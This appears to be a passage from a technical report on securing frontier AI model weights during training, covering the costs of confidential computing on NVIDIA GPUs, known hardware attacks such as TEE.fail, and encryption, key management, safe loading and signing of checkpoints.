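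NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that covers a whole Vera Rubin rack, including its 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including all of NVLink. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

| Generation | GPUs protected together | NVLink traffic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 | Unencrypted | NVIDIA's documentation |
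| Blackwell B200 server | 8 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's documentation and tests by Asad and Grunseid |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | Encrypted | NVIDIA's product descriptions |

The Vera Rubin claims are credible as a description of the design, but they are not measurements, and they cover only a single rack. A run with 8,192 GPUs would need 114 such racks, and traffic between racks would travel through network adapters instead of NVLink.

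### What encryption costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid published the most detailed Blackwell measurements in June 2026. They used one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. They restarted the server between runs because earlier work could leave a GPU in a slow state. One early run without a restart showed 16% overhead for a workload whose actual overhead was 2%.

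Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from low overhead figures. They measured only performance and assumed the system was secure.

| Training test | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
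| 41-billion-parameter model, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

The paper's headline range for training, 10 to 13%, leaves out the result for FP8, an eight-bit number format. Asad and Grunseid explain that FP8 shortens the step, so encrypted communication takes up a larger share of it. Their figures do not fit this explanation well. Without encryption, the FP8 step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one, and encryption added 3.5 seconds to it, compared with 1.85 seconds for the 16-bit step. Until someone explains the difference, an operator should test FP8 training separately.

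If the 13% applied to the whole example cluster, a 90-day run would take about 102 days. The real increase would probably be larger, because the tests did not include traffic between servers.

Almost all of the slowdown in training comes from encrypting NVLink. On four GPUs, encryption reduced bandwidth by 11 to 12% when the copy engines moved the data and by 18% when the GPU's main processors did. The median delay for a small write to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Confidential mode also blocks NVSwitch multicast, which delivers one message to several GPUs, so software that uses it must use another method.

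The paper understates the effect on two common exchanges. In an all-reduce, GPUs add up their gradients and share the total. In an all-to-all, each GPU sends different data to every other, as mixture-of-experts models require. The table prints a loss of 10% for both, but its own speeds give larger losses:

| Exchange | Ordinary speed | Encrypted speed | Printed loss | Recalculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
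| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 10% | 16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 10% | 13% |

Confidential computing slows inference less than training. With well-tuned software, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost 2.8% and 3.6% of its throughput in two sets of tests on eight GPUs, and 1.5% on four. The loss was smaller on four because fewer GPUs took part in each encrypted exchange. Four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

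Those figures are for answers of 2,048 tokens. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt and little for each token after that, so encryption slows long answers proportionally less. Reinforcement-learning workers that produce long attempts should therefore have losses near the lower end of the range.

Software affects the slowdown even more than the length of the answer does. An unmodified serving program lost 34 to 39% of its normal speed on a single GPU, without using NVLink, because confidential mode made the GPU wait after each token until the copy to the host had finished. After Asad and Grunseid moved this copy to a separate thread, the typical loss in tests on another model was about 1% or less. NVIDIA claims up to 98% of normal speed, which agrees with the tuned results but not with those from the unmodified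 software.

### Why the links need encryption hardware

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* how much the same protection can slow training without dedicated hardware. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs to run on the GPUs. On four GPUs, the average training step took 8.68 times as long.

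The cost grows with the number of GPUs because a ring exchange has many stages. With *n* GPUs, each one sends and receives *n* − 1 times while adding the gradients and *n* − 1 times while sharing the totals. Every message needs encryption at one end and decryption at the other:

operations per GPU = 4 × (*n* − 1)

Each GPU would have to encrypt or decrypt data 12 times per exchange with four GPUs and 28 times with eight. The software repeats the exchange for each group of gradients, and GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, had 142 groups. With four GPUs, each would therefore have to encrypt or decrypt 1,704 times in one training step.

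Larger groups reduced the number of exchanges. With the best setting, GPT-2 XL took 3.03 times as long as it did without encryption, compared with 41.6 times at the default setting. The test was harsh because each GPU processed only one example per step, leaving little computation to offset the communication. The researchers checked their encryption programs against NVIDIA's system on only one GPU. The results are a poor guide to Blackwell's overhead, but they suggest that confidential training benefits from fewer, larger messages.

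### The loss of GPUDirect RDMA

The main obstacle for a large training run is moving data between servers. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid describe, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which transfers data directly between GPU memory and the network adapter. The adapter is not part of the protected machine, so the GPU's firewall treats it like any other outside device. Petrie and Aarne (2025) had already noted this restriction in *Part II* of a report on hardware-based guarantees for AI, and suggested that NVIDIA might have to change it to make confidential computing across servers efficient.

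Data for another server therefore takes a longer route. The GPU encrypts it and writes it to the bounce buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and passes it to the adapter. The receiving server does the same in reverse. In the example cluster, each GPU has a 50 GB/s port, but the path between the GPU and the virtual machine carries only about 10 GB/s, so about four-fifths of the port's capacity would go unused.

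At a fifth of the speed, the two seconds of communication in the earlier ten-second training step would take ten seconds, and the whole step would take 18. The cluster's 8,192 GPUs would then do as much work as about 4,550 at full speed. If communication could overlap completely with the eight seconds of computation, the slowdown would lengthen the step from eight seconds to ten.

Even 10 GB/s may be optimistic. Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 GB/s from the host to the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s without confidential computing, and they do not reconcile the 3.5 GB/s figure with the 10 GB/s one. At 3.5 GB/s, the step without overlap would take nearly 37 seconds. Sending and receiving at the same time could also slow the path, because a single core handles each GPU's encryption. All these estimates need testing.

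Encryption overhead affects gradient exchange most because the exchange happens at every step. It is less of a problem when sending new weights to reinforcement-learning workers. If 128 GPUs split one 2 TB copy of the weights evenly, each would receive about 16 GB, which would take 1.6 seconds at 10 GB/s. That delay is negligible if the weights are updated every ten minutes.

For now, confidential computing on this system suits jobs that fit inside one server, such as evaluating a model, fine-tuning a smaller one or running a finished one. A developer who wants to use it for training across 1,024 servers would have to accept much slower training or wait for a way to bring the network adapter inside the trust boundary.

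### Admitting the adapter with TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for admitting a PCIe device to a confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues describe how it works with Intel's and AMD's processors:

1. A trusted security manager on the processor's side authenticates the device and collects measurements of its firmware.
2. The processor and the device encrypt the PCIe link between them with a method called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE).
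3. The virtual machine examines the evidence and decides whether to admit the device.
4. The IOMMU then lets the admitted device read and write the virtual machine's private memory.

An admitted GPU would no longer need the bounce buffer. If the virtual machine admitted the network adapter too, the adapter could transfer data directly to and from protected GPU memory. The processor, the GPU and the adapter would all have to support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them would have to pass IDE traffic through.

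The customer would then have to trust the adapter as well. Attestation should reveal altered firmware, but a flaw in genuine firmware could still expose unencrypted weights. IDE also stops at the adapter, so traffic on the cable beyond it would still need network encryption.

TDISP was not yet usable on these systems in the first half of 2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur presented it in August 2025 as one of two ways to connect a GPU to a protected machine. But Gu and colleagues reported, citing NVIDIA's release notes for its 590 driver, that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only transfers through bounce buffers. Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was "not yet shipping on this stack".

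For Vera Rubin, an operator should ask NVIDIA whether GPUDirect RDMA works between racks in confidential mode, and with which adapters and drivers. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, NVIDIA offers end-to-end network encryption at up to 800 Gb/s on these racks. That would protect traffic on the cables, but the protected machine has not necessarily admitted the card that encrypts the packets.

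### Gaps in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues looked for data that an attacker who controlled the host could still read or change. They tested one H100 at a time, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series. Much of the design is secret, so they studied NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the closed parts and inspected the shared memory directly. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

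The most serious finding was that the system encrypts the contents of each command the driver sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves the surrounding information readable, including the markers that show the current position in the queue. An attacker could use this information to follow the GPU's activity, and might reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the markers.

The GPU's method of erasing memory had a similar weakness. The driver signs its erase commands, so an attacker cannot alter them unnoticed, but the completion signal is unprotected and an attacker could tamper with it. In larger transfers, copying time also increased with the size of the data, which could reveal how much was moving.

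The firewall worked well but did not block all access. In confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads across the GPU's register space still returned values. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the remaining access was harmful.

None of these findings shows an attacker reading model weights. However, the path that carries the weights runs through closed-source CUDA software, and the researchers could examine it less than any other path. They rated both its confidentiality and its integrity as unknown. The design may be sound, but customers have to rely on NVIDIA's assurance that it is.

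Flaws in how the processor protects the virtual machine matter just as much, because the virtual machine holds the session keys and fully controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite several recent attacks on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Operators therefore have to install the processor makers' firmware updates as well as NVIDIA's.

### Attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts a confidential machine's memory, but an attacker with physical access can record the ciphertext as it travels to the memory chips. *TEE.fail*, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025, records it with a small device placed between a DDR5 memory module and its slot. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

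The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts for known values and use it to recognize those values later. This works best when the data has only a few possible values. The researchers used ciphertext patterns to recover secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

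A stolen attestation key undermines the proof the whole system depends on. The researchers could run work on an NVIDIA GPU without confidential protection and still pass attestation. A laboratory that relied on that attestation might send its weights to a machine whose operator could read them. The attacker would not need to open the GPU or tap its memory, which sits inside the chip's package and is much harder to reach.

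According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE.fail attacker needs physical access to the server and must also compromise the operating system's kernel, after which the attack takes three minutes. A cloud provider's own staff could meet both conditions, but an intruder who reached the cluster only over the network would lack physical access.

Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also placed a device on the memory bus. Intel (2025) says they are specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with older DDR4 memory, and lists several later generations as exposed to TEE.fail. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP and says it plans no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

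PCIe link encryption (IDE) also has known flaws. In December 2025, PCI-SIG, which maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three that could cause a device to accept outdated or misdirected data. An attacker needs physical or similarly low-level access to the link to exploit them. The flaws do not affect today's bounce buffers, which use separate encryption, but they will matter once TDISP replaces those buffers.

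| Weakness | Access the attacker needs | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected control data on the H100 | Control of the host | Observing activity and interfering with some commands |
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Physical access to DDR4 memory | Breaking the processor's memory protection |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to DDR5 memory and control of the kernel | Stealing attestation keys |
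| IDE flaws | Physical or low-level access to the PCIe link | Acceptance of outdated or misdirected data |

A laboratory that owns its data centre can reduce the physical risks by controlling who opens its servers and inspecting them after repairs. A customer who rents servers can do neither, and attestation does not detect a device in a memory slot. Confidential computing can protect that customer from a provider's compromised software, but the customer still has to trust anyone with physical access to the machines.

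## Encrypting stored checkpoints and holding the keys

Operators often describe checkpoint storage as "encrypted at rest", which means only that the drives hold encrypted data. Whether an attacker can read a checkpoint depends on which machine decrypts it and who can use that machine.

### Four places to encrypt

An operator can encrypt a checkpoint in the drive, in the storage server, in the file-system client on the compute server, or in the training job before it writes the file. The table shows who can still read the checkpoint in each case, assuming the client can mount the checkpoint directory.

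| Place of encryption | Disk thief | Storage administrator | Host root on a client | Holder of valid credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storage server | No, unless the key is on the stolen hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File-system client | No | No | Yes, if the client has the key | Only on a client that has the key |
| Training job | No | No | Yes, on the job's own servers | Only if the credentials also give access to the key |

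Once a server has unlocked a self-encrypting drive, the drive decrypts everything the server reads. *XTS mode revisited* (Brož and Sedláček, 2025) quotes a common standard for these drives, which aims to protect data "once it leaves the owner's control". This protects data on a stolen or discarded drive, but does not protect it from an attacker who logs in with a stolen account or impersonates the training account from another server.

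Thieves sometimes steal hardware from data centres. RAND cites a Chicago data centre where attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years. A thief who takes a whole storage server may also get the encryption key if it is stored on the server to allow unattended restarts.

Encrypting in the storage server lets an operator use separate keys for different tenants and keep the keys on another machine. The server still needs the keys while it runs, so its administrator can read the files.

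Client-side encryption prevents the storage administrator from reading checkpoints. According to Ceph's documentation, the client does all the encryption and the storage servers never receive the master keys. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2023) reports that Lustre has encrypted both file contents and names since version 2.15. Because the data leaves the client encrypted, it is also protected on the storage network. However, the host processor has to encrypt the data first, which removes the main benefit of GPUDirect Storage.

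Both systems rely on fscrypt, the Linux kernel's file encryption library. The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* warns that once someone has loaded a key, only ordinary file permissions hide the files from other users of the same machine. Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024) adds that the client's file cache holds unencrypted data. File sizes also stay visible, so a storage administrator could tell which files are probably checkpoints.

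If the training job encrypts its own checkpoints, other software on the server handles only encrypted files. An attacker with root on the job's servers can still read the weights in memory, unless confidential computing protects them. But an attacker with root on a development server would be unable to read the checkpoints, even after getting the file system to return them.

### Why disk encryption does not detect changes

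Drives and file systems usually encrypt with a method called AES-XTS. It divides each sector, typically 4,096 bytes, into 16-byte blocks and encrypts each block separately:

ciphertext = AES(key, data XOR *T*) XOR *T*

The value *T* depends on the sector number, the block's position and a second key, so the same data encrypts to different ciphertext in different places. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the data, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010) gives this as the reason AES-XTS does not authenticate data.

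AES-XTS does not detect changes to ciphertext. If an attacker alters one 16-byte block, it decrypts to random-looking bytes. In a file of weights stored as bfloat16, a common two-byte format, those bytes are eight weights, and on average about half of them will have a magnitude of 2 or more, much larger than a typical weight. A few altered blocks could therefore damage the model. An attacker who has kept a sector's earlier ciphertext can also put it back, and it will decrypt correctly to the old data.

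Brož and Sedláček discuss another weakness, which grows with the amount of data encrypted under one key. If two blocks have matching values inside the calculation, an attacker who can overwrite one may be able to choose the contents of the other. The chance of a match is about one in a trillion when one key covers 256 tebibytes, and the lack of authentication is a much bigger problem for checkpoints. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) describes a draft, released by NIST in September 2026, that limits how much data one key may cover.

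AES-GCM authenticates data, but its nonce and tag add 28 bytes to each piece it encrypts. Adding them to every 4,096-byte sector would increase the example's 14 TB checkpoint by about 96 GB. A training job can encrypt larger pieces, and at 4 MiB each the increase is only about 93 MB. The tag should also cover each piece's position and the checkpoint's name, or an attacker could rearrange the pieces without detection.

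Fscrypt leaves out authentication for a similar reason. An older version of its documentation, AlmaLinux's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, explains that authenticated encryption methods are hard to support because they make the data longer. Without authentication, a storage administrator still can't read an encrypted checkpoint but may be able to corrupt it undetected.

### What the encryption costs

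The 14 TB checkpoint, divided among 1,024 servers, comes to 13.7 GB per server. One processor core can encrypt that in about a second at the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured. If the run saves every 30 minutes, encryption uses less than 0.1% of that core's time.

Writing the checkpoint takes longer than encrypting it. With the Rubin design's 5.6 GB/s of storage bandwidth per server, writing would take at least 2.4 seconds. Meta has said its storage for training Llama 3 could sustain 2 TB/s, and at that rate the same checkpoint would take seven seconds. In TierCheck's tests, with much smaller models, writes took up to ten seconds. The job can encrypt one piece while it writes another, so encryption need not lengthen the save.

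This calculation assumes that the software uses the processor's AES instructions. The loss can be large in a poor setup, as in the 2018 Lustre test described earlier, where network encryption cut read speed by 81%.

### A separate key for each checkpoint

If one key encrypted every checkpoint, an attacker who obtained it could read them all. Envelope encryption avoids this by giving each checkpoint its own data key and encrypting, or wrapping, the data keys with a master key. The master key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses keys on request without releasing them.

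1. The job obtains a new, random 256-bit data key for the checkpoint.
2. Each server encrypts its part of the checkpoint with the data key.
3. The HSM wraps the data key with the master key.
4. The job stores the wrapped key with the checkpoint and erases the unwrapped copy.
5. To load the checkpoint, a job sends the wrapped key to a key service and proves that it may use it.
6. The HSM unwraps the data key, and the service sends it to the job over an encrypted connection.

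The HSM handles only 32 bytes per checkpoint, so it does not need to be fast. The servers share a data key, so they must never use the same nonce twice. They can ensure this by starting each nonce with the server's number. If a save fails partway, the next attempt needs a new data key, because otherwise the servers may encrypt different weights with the same key and nonces.

NIST's *Techniques for Key Wrapping* (2026) proposes removing a key-wrapping method based on an older cipher that NIST no longer approves. NIST also plans to reconsider a rule that lets designers combine encryption and authentication methods freely, because some combinations may be insecure. Operators should choose a standard AES key-wrapping method instead of designing their own.

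### Releasing a key to a job

The key service has to decide which jobs may have a key. It could accept a password or token from the job, but an attacker with root on one of the job's servers could steal the credential. With confidential computing, the service can also require attestation from the job's protected machine.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads under Kubernetes, describes a way to release keys to attested workloads. When a job starts, its protected machine creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The release service checks the software, the workload's identity and the rules for the requested key. If the owner of the weights encrypts them before uploading and runs the service that holds the keys, the cloud provider does not control the release of those keys.

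*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a similar exchange for safety tests. The developer checks the machine's attestation report and then encrypts the model so that only that machine can decrypt it. Both designs depend on genuine reports, so stealing an attestation key with TEE.fail would defeat them.

RAND's SL4 recommendations call for a key that the protected machine generates itself and never releases. This suits a finished model that stays on one machine, but a training run may have to restart on different servers, which would also need the key to decrypt its checkpoints.

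Attestation also makes training harder to run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that training on protected machines requires larger infrastructure changes than running inference on them, and makes models harder to debug.

### Approval by several people

Several people can approve the release of a key when someone wants to move a checkpoint to a new location, but they can't approve every restart, because at the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, the job would need a key about nine times a day, often at night.

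An operator can therefore automate key releases within a run and require approval for all others. The automatic rule could let only the job's assigned servers unwrap the run's latest checkpoints. RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass these approvals, for example through an administrator's option to force a change.

Secret sharing enforces approval mathematically by splitting a key into several shares and requiring a minimum number of them to rebuild it. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for running models verifiably, divides its key among several servers. Each server releases its share only to an attested machine, which rebuilds the key in memory and erases it after use.

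Suppose any three of five shares can rebuild a key, and each share has an independent 5% chance of being lost. The operator loses the key only if at least three shares are lost, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. If all five shares were required, the chance of losing the key would be 23%. With the three-share rule, an attacker who has a 5% chance of stealing each share also has about a 0.12% chance of getting the key. These percentages are only illustrative, and giving one administrator access to several shares would raise both probabilities.

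### Rotating and destroying keys

Replacing a master key takes little work because the checkpoints don't have to be re-encrypted. The HSM only unwraps each data key and wraps it again with the new master key. In the example run, the wrapped keys for all 4,320 checkpoints take up about 170 KB, compared with 60 PB for the checkpoints themselves.

This does not help if an attacker already has a data key. The operator then has to re-encrypt the checkpoint with a new data key and delete the old version, including its backups. Even these steps do not protect the checkpoint if the attacker has already copied the old version.

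Destroying keys is a quick way to delete data, but it is harder with envelope encryption if the wrapped key is stored beside the checkpoint, because every backup then contains a copy of that key. Deleting the original wrapped key leaves the backups readable to anyone who can use the master key, and destroying the master key makes every other checkpoint unreadable too.

An operator can solve this with an intermediate key for each expiry date. The intermediate key wraps the data keys of all checkpoints due for deletion on that date, and the key service holds it separately from the checkpoints and their backups. Destroying that key deletes the whole group. Servers must also clear their memory, because files a client has decrypted may remain in its cache.

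### Losing a key

If every copy of a key is lost, the checkpoints encrypted with it cannot be recovered. A running job still has the current weights in GPU memory and can save them under a new key, but a job that has stopped has nothing to restart from.

A temporary failure of the key service is more likely. A run that stops unexpectedly about every three hours has roughly a 28% chance of stopping during an hour-long outage. If it did, it couldn't recover until the service returned, and all 8,192 GPUs would sit idle. The operator needs at least two HSMs in different places and should regularly test whether a new server can load an old checkpoint.

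Recovery copies of keys give an attacker more targets, so RAND's SL5 rules ban alternative ways to retrieve keys. A laboratory that follows this rule accepts that a mistake with the keys could destroy a model that took months to train.

Published accounts give some support to the view that managing keys is harder than encryption. Buisson (2022) reported in *Lustre Client Encryption* that administrators could archive encrypted Lustre files only if they had the key. But a backup system with the key can read every checkpoint, which defeats the aim of shutting out storage administrators. A year later, Lustre's developers had a prototype for copying files in encrypted form, but backup from the client and archiving without the key were still planned. By then, Buisson described performance as good.

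These accounts come from developers, and operators have published little about lost keys or failed recoveries. Encrypting checkpoints in the training job avoids the Lustre backup problem, because the backup system can copy the encrypted files like any others.

### Checkpoint files that can run code

A checkpoint can be dangerous to open even if it decrypts correctly. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions. An attacker who replaces the file may be able to run code on every server that loads it, and that code would have access to the weights and the data key.

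Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has loaded only numerical data and a short list of approved object types by default. This is safer, but in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a file run code in earlier versions even with the restriction turned on.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores no executable instructions. Each file begins with the names, number types, shapes and positions of its arrays, followed by the numbers. The format suits weights and the optimizer's averages, but a full checkpoint also includes settings and counters. An operator should check that the training software doesn't save those with pickle.

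*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before it enters a trusted system. The gate checks the file format, enforces safe loading and scans for dangerous contents. It verifies signatures only "when present", so an operator who relies on them also needs a rule that blocks unsigned checkpoints. The gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the model and records the decision.

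### Signed checkpoints

An AES-GCM tag shows that someone with the data key wrote the data. In the example, that could be any of the 1,024 servers, or an evaluation system that had the key only to read the checkpoint. A digital signature identifies the source more precisely because only the signer has the private key. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If an attacker alters a file or swaps in one from another checkpoint, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The tool can sign with an ordinary private key or through Sigstore, a service that links signatures to login identities and records them in a public log. A laboratory may prefer a private key or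 a private log, because public entries could reveal when it saves its models.

Hashing can take longer than encryption. One core computing SHA-256, a common hash, at about 2 GB/s would need about seven seconds to hash a server's 13.7 GB. Eight cores, each hashing one GPU's file, would need less than a second.

*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a small prototype that signs a fine-tuned checkpoint and records its version and training time in a log that nobody can edit. The paper claims operators could deploy the method immediately. The prototype shows that existing tools can sign a checkpoint, but it is little evidence that they can sign 8,192 files every half hour.

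A signature covers only the exact files that the signer hashed, so a compressed copy of a model needs its own signature. In *Attestable Audits*, the protected machine compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions.

Software should check the hashes of the data it has loaded into memory, not of the files in storage, because NeVerMore's attack on reads leaves the stored copy unchanged. A model with a valid signature can still be corrupted, because a compromised training job can sign a corrupted model.

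### Old checkpoints with valid signatures

An attacker who can't forge a signature can still replace the newest checkpoint with an older one. The old files are unaltered, so their signature is valid. If the example run restarted from the previous day's checkpoint, it would lose a day of work on 8,192 GPUs. Replacing a finished model with an earlier version could be worse, because the earlier version might lack the finished model's safety training.

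To prevent this, the signed manifest should include the run's name and a number that increases with every save. The loading software also needs to get the latest number from a source the attacker can't change, such as the key service. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) includes a similar check in a different kind of weight protection, where the loader rejects models with an outdated key version.

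The key service can enforce the rule by refusing to unwrap the data key of an outdated checkpoint. The rule needs an exception, because developers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint on purpose when training becomes unstable. An operator can require a second person to approve each return, using a single-use approval that names the exact checkpoint.
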